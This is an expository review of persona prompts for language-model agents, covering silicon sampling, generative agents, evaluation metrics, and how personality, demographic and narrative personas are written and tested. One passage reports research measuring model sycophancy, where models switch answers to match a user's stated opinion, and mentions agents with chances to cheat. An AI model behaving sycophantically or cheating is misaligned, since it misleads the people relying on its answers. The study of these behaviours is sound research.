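# Personality, demographic and narrative personas as prompts for LLM agents: types, uses and known weaknesses

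## What a persona prompt is and how its results are measured

A persona prompt is text that instructs a language model to answer or act as a described person, who may be real or invented. The description can be as short as "you are an outgoing person" or as long as an interview transcript. It usually contains psychological traits, demographic attributes such as age and income, or a life story. Survey researchers use persona prompts to obtain answers without recruiting respondents, companies to create test customers, and game designers to create characters.

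### How a description changes what a model writes

In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) defines a large language model as a neural network that is trained on large collections of writing and generates text by predicting what comes next. The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to reduce its prediction error. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text.

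The prompt is the text that the model starts from. A language model is a conditional probability distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens so far. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Out of One, Many*. The word "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the prompt differs.

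A persona prompt works in this way. If "Politically, I am a strong Republican" stands before a question about voting, the model gives more probability to the words that tend to follow such a sentence. The description does not change the model itself, so it has no effect on a later call that leaves it out. As the formula shows, the answer also depends on the rest of the conditioning text, including the wording of the question and the list of permitted answers, and on what the model learned in training.

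The model outputs probabilities, so the researcher has to decide how to turn them into an answer. The researcher can read them directly, as Argyle and colleagues did when they recorded how probable each candidate's name was as the continuation of "In 2016, I voted for". Alternatively, the software can draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different calls. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software takes the most likely one.

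The form of a persona prompt depends on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so its persona prompt is the opening of a document, typically a first-person backstory that stops where the answer should begin. Developers train most models further, on instructions paired with good answers and on human rankings of the model's outputs. The resulting instruction-tuned model treats "answer as a retired nurse from Ohio" as a request. Türkoğlu distinguishes this training from prompting because instruction tuning changes the model's weights, while instructions and examples in a prompt do not.

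Instruction tuning also gives the model a default character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in its first phase of training to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional figures, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that chatbot users meet. They call all these characters personas, a wider use of the word than the one here. If they are right, using a persona prompt with an instruction-tuned model means asking it to play a character other than the one its developers trained it to produce. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

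An LLM agent is a language model inside software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by browsing a website or talking to other agents. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides the typical design into four modules: a profile, a memory, a planner and a component that turns decisions into actions. The profile describes who the agent is, and designers usually write it into the prompt, which makes it a persona prompt that applies throughout the task.

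Wang and colleagues find that designers write profiles by hand, have a language model generate them, or convert the records of real people into sentences. The method matters because someone can check recorded detail (content from a real person's answers, interview or behaviour) against the facts, but there are no facts to check invented detail against (content a model made up to complete a description).

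### Silicon samples and generative agents

The use of persona prompts to simulate survey respondents goes back largely to Argyle and colleagues, who used OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and data from American surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For each human participant, they filled in a template with that person's recorded answers, such as "Racially, I am white. I am male. Financially, I am upper-class." The template ended with the start of a reply to a survey question, which GPT-3 completed. They called the resulting set of answers, which stands in for a sample of human respondents, a silicon sample.

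People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate, so a model trained on their text learns the wrong mix of backgrounds. If V is a vote and B is a backstory, the model's joint distribution is P(V, B) = P(V | B) P(B), and the error is in P(B). To correct this, Argyle and colleagues kept the model's P(V | B) and replaced its P(B) with the distribution of backgrounds in a nationally representative survey.

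For example, suppose a model predicts a 30% chance of a Republican vote when given a young person's backstory and 60% when given an old person's. If young people wrote four-fifths of the training text and old people wrote the rest, the overall figure is 36%. Reweighting to a survey population that is half young and half old raises it to 45%. The corrected figure is only as accurate as the model's conditional probabilities, which reweighting doesn't change.

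For that remaining condition Argyle and colleagues coined the term algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those within human groups. They proposed four tests of it:

- People cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
- A reader can infer key parts of the backstory from the answer.
- The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
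- Attitudes, backgrounds and behaviour go together in the generated data as they do in human data.

They set no numerical thresholds and asked for repeated support across measures and groups. They limited the claim to groups. Each backstory came from one participant, but they neither expected the model's answer to match that participant's nor checked whether it did.

The procedure has since become routine. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes it: researchers prompt the model with a set of personas, treat each call as one draw from the answers such a person might give, and combine the draws to estimate the population's answers.

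A second line of work began with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which filled a small simulated town with 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT. Each began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, has a wife who teaches at a college and a son who studies music theory, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The software split the paragraph into phrases and stored each one as a memory. It then added whatever the agent observed, and before each action it retrieved the memories that scored highest on recency, importance and relevance to the situation. It also periodically had the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, then stored them and used them to plan the agent's day. In this design the persona is only a starting point, and by the second simulated day much of what shapes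 the agent's behaviour is its accumulated history.

Park and colleagues wanted believable behaviour. John Lin does not represent a real person, so there are no real answers to check his against. The value of a silicon sample depends on how its answers compare with those of the people it represents.

### What people use persona prompts for

Simulating survey respondents remains a common use of personas. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tests synthetic panels built with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that proposals for using simulated respondents in marketing research mostly concern the early stages of a project, such as pretesting questions and running pilot studies. A more ambitious variant is the digital twin, a persona built from one real person's recorded data and meant to answer as that person.

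Persona-prompted models can also stand in for users when companies test their products. *Back in Style* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one language model plays the customer and another system plays the service agent. The simulated customer receives a persona, a task and details such as a name and contact information, and the pipeline scores the resulting conversation. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses. Persona-prompted agents click and rate items to test recommender systems, and they navigate live webpages so that a company can estimate which of two versions will do better before customers see either.

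The same paper also describes developers using personas to vary the text on which they train and evaluate new models, rather than to study people. Collections such as PersonaHub and Nemotron Personas contain very large numbers of synthetic descriptions for this purpose. For example, a developer can request a mathematics problem once with a carpenter persona and once with a nurse persona.

*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts simulations of social life by scale into those of a single person or type of person, those of a small group with a shared task such as reviewing a paper, and those of a whole society in which opinions spread. The first category includes characters from films and novels, where the test is whether the agent stays recognisably in character.

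Each of these uses needs something different from the personas. A pollster may need only an accurate average opinion. A firm that wants to know which of its customers will buy needs the personas to rank customers correctly by how likely they are to buy, and can tolerate a somewhat inaccurate average. A team looking for weak points in a chatbot needs a realistic spread of customers, including impatient and confused ones as well as typical ones.

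### Four measures

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares personas with people on four measures, calculated separately for each question.

The **difference of means** is the average persona answer minus the average human answer. Peng and colleagues ignore the sign and divide by the standard deviation of the human answers (a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average), which makes questions with different scales comparable. The best score is zero, which means the two averages are equal.

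**Individual-level accuracy** compares each person's answers with those of the persona built to represent them. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average gap between their answers to the length of the scale, so a perfect score is 1. A scale from 1 to 7 has a length of 6, so if a person answers 5 and their persona answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

These accuracy scores look more impressive than they are, because a persona that always answers 4 on this scale is never more than three points off and so never scores below 0.5. If people's answers are spread evenly over the seven points, that persona averages 0.714. An accuracy score therefore means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is the empty persona, which is the same prompt with no information about the individual.

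**Correlation across people** also requires pairs of persona and human answers, and measures how well the personas reproduce who scores higher and who lower on a question. It runs from −1 (the order is reversed) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the persona answers rise in a straight line with the human ones). The correlation is undefined when every persona gives the same answer, and Peng and colleagues set it to 0 in that case.

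Some studies instead take one person at a time and correlate the simulated answers with the real ones across questions, which is a much easier test. Nearly everybody, for example, agrees more strongly that children should learn to read than that taxes should double. Using the same set of answers for every respondent would reproduce that pattern and score well without capturing any differences between respondents.

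The **ratio of standard deviations** is the standard deviation of the persona answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means equal spread. A value below 1 means the personas' answers vary less than those of the people they represent, which is called under-dispersion.

An example with three people shows how the measures can give different results. The people answer 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Persona set A gives 4, 4 and 4 for them, and persona set B gives 4, 5 and 6.

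| Measure | Perfect score | Set A (4, 4, 4) | Set B (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0 | 0 | 1 point too high |
| Individual-level accuracy | 1 | 0.778 | 0.833 |
| Correlation across people | 1 | none (set to 0) | 1 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Set A's answers are off by 2, 0 and 2 points. The average gap is 1.33, or 0.222 of the scale, so its accuracy is 0.778. Its mean is exact, but its answers don't show how the people differ from one another, and an empty persona could have produced them. Set B's answers are off by 2, 1 and 0 points, an average of 1, so its accuracy is 0.833. Its correlation is perfect because each answer equals 3 plus half the person's own. Adding 3 raises the mean to 5, compared with the people's mean of 4, and halving reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1, but neither change affects the correlation.

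So a set of personas can pass one measure and fail another, and which set is better depends on the task. Set A is better for estimating the average opinion, but only set B is useful for identifying the person most in favour.

The difference of means and the ratio of standard deviations need no pairs, so a researcher can compute them from a poll's published results. However, they cannot detect answers attached to the wrong people. If the three personas of set B give their answers in reverse, as 6, 5 and 4, the mean and the spread stay the same, while the correlation falls from 1 to −1 and the accuracy from 0.833 to 0.611.

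## Choosing the type of information: personality, demographics or life story

The first decision in writing a persona prompt is which facts about the person to include. This matters because the model fills in whatever the prompt omits, and personality traits, demographics and life stories each omit different things.

### Three types of persona

A **personality persona** describes psychological traits. Researchers usually take these from the Big Five, a standard psychological model that scores people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (how easily someone becomes anxious or upset). A designer can choose the level of each trait freely or copy the levels from a real person's answers to a personality questionnaire. The persona is meant to shift the model's tone and choices in a general direction. For instance, an extraverted test customer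 should chat more with a service agent than an introverted one.

Personality traits don't describe a person's circumstances. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models only personality-test answers and asked them to write complete personas, so the models had to invent details such as gender, occupation and political orientation.

A **demographic persona** lists group attributes such as age, sex, education, income and region. In one condition of *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the whole persona was four lines giving sex, age, education and income. These attributes usually come from survey or census records. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, recommend copying whole individual records, because people assembled from separate totals can have very unlikely combinations of attributes. For example, randomly combining totals for age and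 marital status would produce far too many widowed twenty-year-olds.

Researchers use demographic personas to reproduce differences between groups, and a set of these personas can match the make-up of a population. But demographic personas omit the many differences between people with the same attributes. Venkit, Li and colleagues asked 124 people in the United States 141 questions and compared every pair of participants (*The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, 2026). The correlation between two people's demographic similarity and the similarity of their answers was only 0.132, so demographic similarity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how alike their answers were.

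A **narrative persona** tells a life story, taken from an interview, a few short essays or text that a language model wrote. The aim is a consistent individual whose answers on different subjects fit together because they follow from one history. Narratives tend to omit plain facts, since people telling their life story seldom mention their income bracket. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) generated backstories with questions from an oral-history project, starting with a request for the story of the person's life. Matching the set of personas to a human sample required each persona's demographics, so where a backstory did not mention an attribute, a model estimated a probability for each possible value.

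Recorded and invented narratives look alike. *Synthetic Persona Needs Explicit Grounding and Standardized Reporting* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers risk treating a vivid narrative as evidence of realism.

### One person written three ways

Consider an invented woman who works for a county road department in Michigan. As a personality persona she might read:

> You are highly conscientious and quite introverted. You stay calm under pressure, you are slow to trust people, and you prefer familiar routines to new experiences.

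As a demographic persona:

> Age: 54. Sex: female. Race: white. Education: high school diploma. Occupation: dispatcher, county road department. Household income: $47,000. Marital status: divorced. State: Michigan.

And as a narrative persona:

> I've dispatched trucks for the county for nineteen years. I took the job after my husband left, because working nights meant I could be home when my daughter got up for school. One winter the county wanted to hand the plowing to a contractor. I went to every board meeting and said nothing until the last one, when I stood up and read out how many nights each driver had worked that January. The board dropped the plan. My daughter wants me to move to Denver, and I tell her I'm thinking about it.

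Suppose a survey asks whether local governments should hire private contractors to run public services. A model given only the traits can infer at most a mild dislike of change, and it has to make up the country, the job and any reason to care. The demographic attributes show that she is a public employee, which makes opposition more likely. But many public employees favour contracting out, and only the life story comes close to stating whether she does.

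The story loses most of this advantage on a question about immigration. The model has to infer her politics, and it may derive a complete political outlook from one dispute over jobs. It also has to infer her race, income and exact age, which the demographic version would have stated. The story only implies her traits. She seems quiet and persistent, but her behavior in a single episode may reflect her circumstances that winter more than her character.

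Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Identifying Missing Relevant Personas for Faithful User Simulation* that researchers who simulate users often assume the persona is sufficient without checking whether it lacks critical information. A simple check is to read the prompt next to each planned question and note what the model would have to make up.

None of the three versions would show how the dispatcher changes from one situation to another. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) treats this as a fault of every persona written in advance, including an interview transcript. Personality psychologists find that trait-related behaviour varies more within one person across situations than between people. The dispatcher may be silent with strangers and talkative on the radio, but the prompt describes her as introverted in both situations.

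### Values, occupations and behaviour records

Some common persona content is harder to classify. *SPeCtrum* (2025), a framework for representing real individuals, groups values with traits and measures both with established questionnaires. But political leaning and religion often appear in lists of demographic attributes.

In practice, how closely a stated value relates to the question matters more. "You value tradition" is general enough to work like a trait, but a narrower attitude can decide the result on its own. *Personas Are Not People* gives the example of testing different versions of an alert. If the persona is described as distrusting the authorities, the test predicts that no version will work, but without that line it predicts that all of them will.

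*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses values on a larger scale. Its personas represent about 1,200 World Values Survey participants, who each answered roughly 290 questions. The researchers added demographic features and a communication style to each participant's values.

An occupation can be one attribute among several or the entire persona. "You are a mathematician" is usually meant to make the model work like a mathematician, not to reproduce mathematicians' opinions on other subjects. Wang and colleagues mention ChatDev and MetaGPT, systems in which each agent takes a role in a software team. These roles do not represent particular people, so the test is whether the software works.

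Behaviour records, such as purchases and clicks, are more a source of persona content than a type of it, because someone has to turn them into text. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), a language model converts each user's activity into a profile. The profile's spending statistics come from the records, while the age, gender and income are inferred from behaviour. The model also writes a summary of the user's interests. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) uses a model to write a narrative explaining the reasoning behind a person's past decisions. The decisions are real, but the model's explanation of them may be wrong.

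Many prompts combine several types of information. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) combines a high, medium or low level of each Big Five trait with other variables, including mental health. The researchers drew nearly all the values at random with equal probability, which covers many combinations but does not reproduce how often they occur among people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that Nemotron Personas, a large synthetic collection, combines about 22 fields, including education, career goals, hobbies and internet use.

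How much information to include is a separate choice from which type to use. *More Is Not More* (2026) describes each of its 20 personas at four levels of detail, from a bare role to a full profile, with each level containing everything in the one below. Another scheme sorts personas into four tiers by how much of the content a language model wrote.

### How the types compare on the same questions

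Venkit and colleagues gave models different parts of their participants' questionnaires and then asked 72 other questions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, several of which now have successors. These are their results for GPT-4o:

| Content of the persona | Correlation across questions | Exact matches | Effect of demographics, compared with people |
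|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 20.5% | not reported |
| Demographics | 0.624 | 35.1% | +101% |
| Demographics and narratives | 0.642 | 37.7% | +8% |
| Demographics and traits | 0.656 | 38.6% | +76% |
| Demographics, traits, narratives and social behaviour | 0.667 | 39.7% | −6% |
| Traits and narratives | 0.658 | 39.7% | −56% |

The correlations look high because they are calculated across questions within each participant, which is the easier of the two tests. Even with no persona, the model reaches a correlation of 0.448. Adding traits and narratives to demographics raises the correlation only slightly. The fullest persona's lead also needs some caution, because the paper lists social behaviour both among the facts given to the model and among the subjects tested.

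The last column shows a much larger difference. It compares how strongly demographic similarity predicts similar answers among the personas and among real people. With demographics alone, the link was about twice as strong among the personas. This is over-determination, which means that a persona's attributes determine the model's answers more strongly than the same attributes determine real people's answers. Adding narratives removed most of the excess, while adding traits removed only about a quarter. Leaving demographics out made the link weaker than it is among people, which is also an error if the purpose is to study group differences.

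The researchers also tested GPT-4o personas on a second set of 441 questions from SimBench, a collection of social surveys. They measured how often the personas chose the most common answer in the matching demographic group. Personas with demographics alone did so 51.8% of the time, those with demographics and traits 53.1%, and those with demographics and narratives 55.7%. Narratives scored higher than traits on this set but lower on the 72 questions.

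Ye and colleagues found that the best persona content depends on the subject. They matched personas to real survey respondents and tested them with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. One task, scored from 0 to 1, was to tell real news headlines from fake ones. Adding a model-written life story to the demographics raised the average error from 0.257 to 0.304 with GPT-5.2 and from 0.192 to 0.203 with Claude, but lowered it from 0.235 to 0.217 with DeepSeek.

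Their own method uses software to search a database of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects for characteristics that predict the outcome. The software selects three and assigns each persona a level of each that fits its demographics. For the headline task, these characteristics included cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition before accepting it. This method had the lowest error with all three models, at 0.216, 0.171 and 0.192.

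Much of that gain came from a more accurate average. With GPT-5.2, the average score was off by 0.248 when personas contained only demographics and by 0.118 when they contained the selected characteristics. On attitudes to income redistribution, the method had no consistent advantage, and with GPT-5.2 the plain demographic persona had the smallest error. A psychological characteristic is therefore worth including when there is evidence that it predicts the answers under study, and a general personality profile may not include that characteristic.

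### Other ways to classify personas

*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) sorts personas by whom they portray. A demographic persona portrays a kind of person, a character persona portrays a well-known real or fictional figure, and an individualized persona portrays a specific user and is continually updated with that user's data. One agent can combine all three types. For example, an agent that plays Socrates as a private tutor portrays an ancient Greek philosopher (demographic) and a famous individual (character), and it adapts to its student (individualized).

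This scheme helps identify where the model's knowledge has to come from. Training data may be enough for a group, but a character needs books or scripts, and an individual needs personal records. The scheme also helps anticipate errors. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which uses much the same division, names stereotyping as the main challenge for groups and "character hallucination" for characters, as when an agent playing Socrates writes computer code. The scheme does not help with choosing between traits and attributes, because its demographic category includes hobbies, occupations and personality types.

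Wang and colleagues instead separate a profile's content from its source, making clear that any type of content can come from any source. They divide content into basic, psychological and social information, where social information describes an agent's relationships with other agents. Agents in a simulated town need these relationships, which simulated survey respondents can usually do without.

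Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) coded 122 papers on role-playing agents for *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* and found six kinds of persona content: demographics, psychological traits, beliefs and values, skills, activity history and social relationships. Demographics and traits were the most frequent, while activity history and relationships were much less common. Beliefs and values mattered particularly in simulations of how opinions spread, and skills in education and writing. A designer can use these findings to see what comparable projects have included, though what researchers usually do may differ from what works.

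*SPeCtrum* comes closest to the division into traits, attributes and life stories. Its three components are social identity from a demographic questionnaire, personal identity from scales of traits and values, and life context from short essays on preferences and daily routines. Venkit and colleagues divide the material more finely, into eight facets:

- demographics (13 questions)
- social behaviour, such as media use and trust in institutions (37)
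- values and motivations (22)
- personality traits (30)
- everyday habits and preferences (13)
- identity narratives (10)
- professional identity (10)
- creativity (6)

This list comes with example questions, so it is most useful to someone who can still interview the people concerned. In one narrative item, participants describe a moment when several paths were open to them, and in a creativity item they invent a holiday. The list is slow and expensive to use, since the questionnaire took two hours and each participant received $50.

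*Mapping Personas to Text Transformations*, a 2026 workshop paper by Sillano, De Russis and colleagues, classifies persona information for a different purpose, which is to rewrite text for particular readers. It describes a reader by demographics, domain knowledge, cognitive attributes and context, and links each to specific edits, such as simpler terms for readers with low domain knowledge. The researchers left out background and beliefs because they could not define corresponding edits, which makes the scheme unsuitable for simulating opinions.

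Sillano and colleagues' scheme lets a writer trace each change to its cause. In their demonstration, GPT-5.4 rewrote a sentence about the second law of thermodynamics for a 16-year-old with no physics. The step that simplified vocabulary changed "isolated system" to "closed system". In physics, a closed system can still exchange heat with its surroundings, so its entropy can fall and the new sentence is false. The error survived all the later steps. Sillano and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme with readers. They also cite evidence that personas can change a model's output unpredictably and do not reliably improve its performance.

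### What people put in their prompts

Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, analysed 83 persona prompts from 27 research articles. They listed every item of information about a person that the prompts mentioned and counted 150:

| Category | Items | Share | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 78 | 52.0% | age (16), name (12), occupation (11), gender (11) |
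| Attitudes | 19 | 12.7% | personality (4) |
| Summary | 18 | 12.0% | background (8) |
| Behaviours | 18 | 12.0% | interests (5) |
| Context | 17 | 11.3% | challenges (5) |

Of the 27 articles, 21 included at least one demographic item in their prompts, four included personality, and one included significant life events.

Of the 27 articles, 22 used a model to generate personas, and only 7 used personas to predict something. Most of the items are therefore details that researchers asked a model to write, such as a name and an age for a fictional customer, so these figures do not directly describe how people write prompts that tell a model to answer as someone.

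The sample is also narrow. It comes from research on human-computer interaction and covers only articles that printed their prompts, about half of the 52 the researchers started with. GPT models made up 76% of the model uses they counted. The lead researcher alone extracted the 150 items. The demographic share also depends on what counts as demographic. Without "name", which the researchers included, it would be 66 of 138 items, or 48%, though demographics would still be by far the largest category.

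A later review by the same group, *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the dependence on one family of models has continued. It found that 86% of 81 articles used only GPT models and that 45% did not evaluate their personas. Reporting is often incomplete too. *Whose Personae?* (2025) found that half the papers it reviewed named no sociodemographic attributes in their main text.

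### Matching the type to the purpose

Demographics are often the easiest information to obtain, which may help explain why they dominate. But the purpose of a persona is a better guide to what it should contain than ease of access.

| Purpose | Type of information to start with | Main known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the temperament of characters or test customers | Personality | The model invents the person's gender, work and politics |
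| Estimate how groups differ, or match a population | Demographic | Over-determination: attributes affect the answers more than they do among people |
| Keep an invented character consistent over a long task | Narrative | Readers mistake a vivid story for a realistic one |
| Predict a particular person's answers | Narrative from an interview, with other recorded answers | The record does not cover the subject, or is out of date |
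| Study opinions on one issue | Demographic, with measured values | A stated attitude decides the answer in advance |
| Predict what customers will do on a website | Behaviour records rewritten as a profile | The model draws wrong conclusions about the customer |
| Divide work among agents | Occupational role | The role changes the output without improving it |
| Adapt a text for a kind of reader | Knowledge, reading level and context | Simplifying the text changes its meaning |

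## Writing personality traits into the prompt

A designer who wants one test customer to be trusting and another to be suspicious has to express the difference in words or numbers. Most trait prompts use terms and scales from personality psychology, which has established lists of traits and ways to score them.

### Trait models and questionnaires

The Big Five rests on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that if a difference between people matters in daily life, their language will have words for it. Psychologists collected ratings of people on long lists of adjectives and looked for adjectives that go together. For example, raters who call someone talkative usually also call them energetic and rarely call them silent. The adjectives fell into five groups, which became the five traits.

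The HEXACO model has six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of agents in a shared simulated world, describes honesty-humility as covering fairness, sincerity and the tendency to exploit others. This trait is therefore useful for agents that may get a chance to cheat. HEXACO also defines some traits differently from the Big Five. A quick temper counts as low agreeableness in HEXACO but mostly as neuroticism in the Big Five, so agreeableness scores do not mean quite the same thing in the two models.

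Both models come with questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, and a common HEXACO test has 60. A trait score is the average of the answers to that trait's statements, after reversing the answers to statements where agreement indicates a low level of the trait. For example, agreeing with the HEXACO statement "I would be quite bored by a visit to an art gallery" indicates low openness, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, and a 5 becomes a 1.

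Researchers can give the same questionnaires to a language model. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, gave the Big Five Inventory 20 times to each of three OpenAI models with no persona. These are the average scores for the two newer models, next to those from an earlier study of people:

| Trait | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
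|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Even without a persona, the models describe themselves as unusually curious, dutiful, kind and calm. A kind persona therefore requires little change, while a hostile or anxious one goes against the model's training.

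### Four ways to write a trait

Here is low agreeableness written in four ways:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Graded adjectives | You are very uncooperative, very distrustful and a bit harsh. |
| Score | Your agreeableness is 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. |
| Percentile | You are less agreeable than 95% of adults. |
| Behaviour | When a colleague asks to swap shifts, you ask what you will get in return. |

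**Graded adjectives** come from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They took pairs of opposite adjectives from the research behind the Big Five and added more where a trait had too few, bringing the total to 104 adjectives. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" turn each pair into nine levels. For extraversion, the scale runs from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative".

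**Scores** are the shortest option and can be copied directly from a real person's questionnaire. Sakai and colleagues listed the five traits with a number for each. A number means little unless you know how people usually score on that trait. In their human figures, 3.66 is the average for agreeableness, but for neuroticism it is higher than about three-quarters of people score, if scores follow a bell curve.

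**Percentiles** solve this problem because they state where someone stands relative to others. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) used them to define one of its traits, giving each persona a level from 0 to 4 with boundaries at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of people's test scores. The paper also compared prompts that described traits to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in numbers with prompts that used graded words. For profiles copied from real participants, the summary measure of error between assigned and measured levels was slightly smaller with numbers (0.53) than with words (0.61).

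**Descriptions of behaviour** show what the trait looks like in practice. *Is persona enough for personality?* (Ji, Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write two sentences for each end of each HEXACO trait. A persona low in extraversion included "You prefer quiet activities alone, such as reading or hobbies." Such sentences have to be checked before use. The description of high agreeableness began with forgiving others but went on to "You tend to hold grudges and be critical", which describes low agreeableness.

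Ji and colleagues then gave 1,000 of these personas the HEXACO test. GPT-3.5 reproduced the assigned high or low level 72% of the time, and 99% of the errors were low traits that came out high. Each description left out one trait, and the model tended to score high on it too. GPT-4 Turbo showed a similar pattern on 100 personas. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to state every trait that matters, including those that should be average.

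### Self-description and writing

A trait prompt may change how the model answers a personality questionnaire, the style and content of what it writes, and the choices it makes in a task. Researchers need to test these separately, because a prompt that works for one may not work for another.

Questionnaire answers are the easiest to change. Serapio-García and colleagues set one trait at a time to each of the nine levels and gave the model a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, scores rose with the assigned level, with a rank correlation of at least 0.80. On a scale of 1 to 5, scores for Flan-PaLM 540B, an early Google model, rose by an average of 3.67 points between the lowest and highest levels, while those for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct rose by only 0.78.

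Setting all five traits at once is harder than setting one. The agreeableness score of Flan-PaLM 8B rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set the others as well. With all five set, the scores of GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM shifted much more, by an average of at least 2.5 points. All these models now have successors.

A high score on the questionnaire is weak evidence, because the prompt nearly contains the answer. A model told that it is "extremely talkative" only has to match words to agree that it is talkative, so the questionnaire mainly checks that the model uses the description.

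Writing is a better test than a questionnaire because the model has to express the trait without being asked about it. Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts as 2,250 personas and used separate software to estimate personality from the posts. For GPT-4o, the correlation between assigned and estimated trait levels ranged from 0.74 for neuroticism to 0.89 for agreeableness. Flan-PaLM often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "stressed" in posts for extremely neurotic personas, and words such as "happy" and "relaxing" in posts for extremely calm ones.

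The link between questionnaire scores and posts may even be too strong. Across the four models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with personality estimates from the posts, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The models' posts seem to be mostly about the trait, whereas a real person's posts also depend on their job, their friends and what happened that day. Trait prompts also brought in unrelated content, such as conservative political views in posts by personas with extremely low openness.

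### Self-reports and choices

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act in line with the traits they report. It covered 12 instruction-tuned models: four Llama models, four Qwen models, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and most of the developers have since released newer models.

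The first experiment used general system prompts with no assigned trait. The models filled in questionnaires and then did tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the possible links between a reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did better: 68% of all links went in the human direction for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model.

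The second experiment added trait prompts, written in three different ways. One set made the model agreeable. To measure sycophancy, Han and colleagues had the model answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user had stated the opposite opinion, and recorded how often it switched. Another set gave the model strong self-regulation, meaning control over its impulses. They tested this with a card game in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties.

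Logistic regressions tested how well each measurement predicted whether the model had received the trait prompt. A self-reported agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had received the agreeable persona by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95). For sycophancy the factor was about 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03), so it was almost no help in predicting the persona. Across the three ways of writing the persona, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The self-regulation prompt also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

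A small effect on behaviour is partly to be expected from an accurate simulation. Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, point out that the correlation between a trait and behaviour in a single task is typically only 0.10 to 0.20 in people. At 0.15, someone two standard deviations more agreeable than average would be expected to conform only 0.3 standard deviations more than average. Weak correlations explain the first experiment less well, because they should produce few significant results, but most of those should still go in the same direction as in people.

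### Recovering traits from a life story

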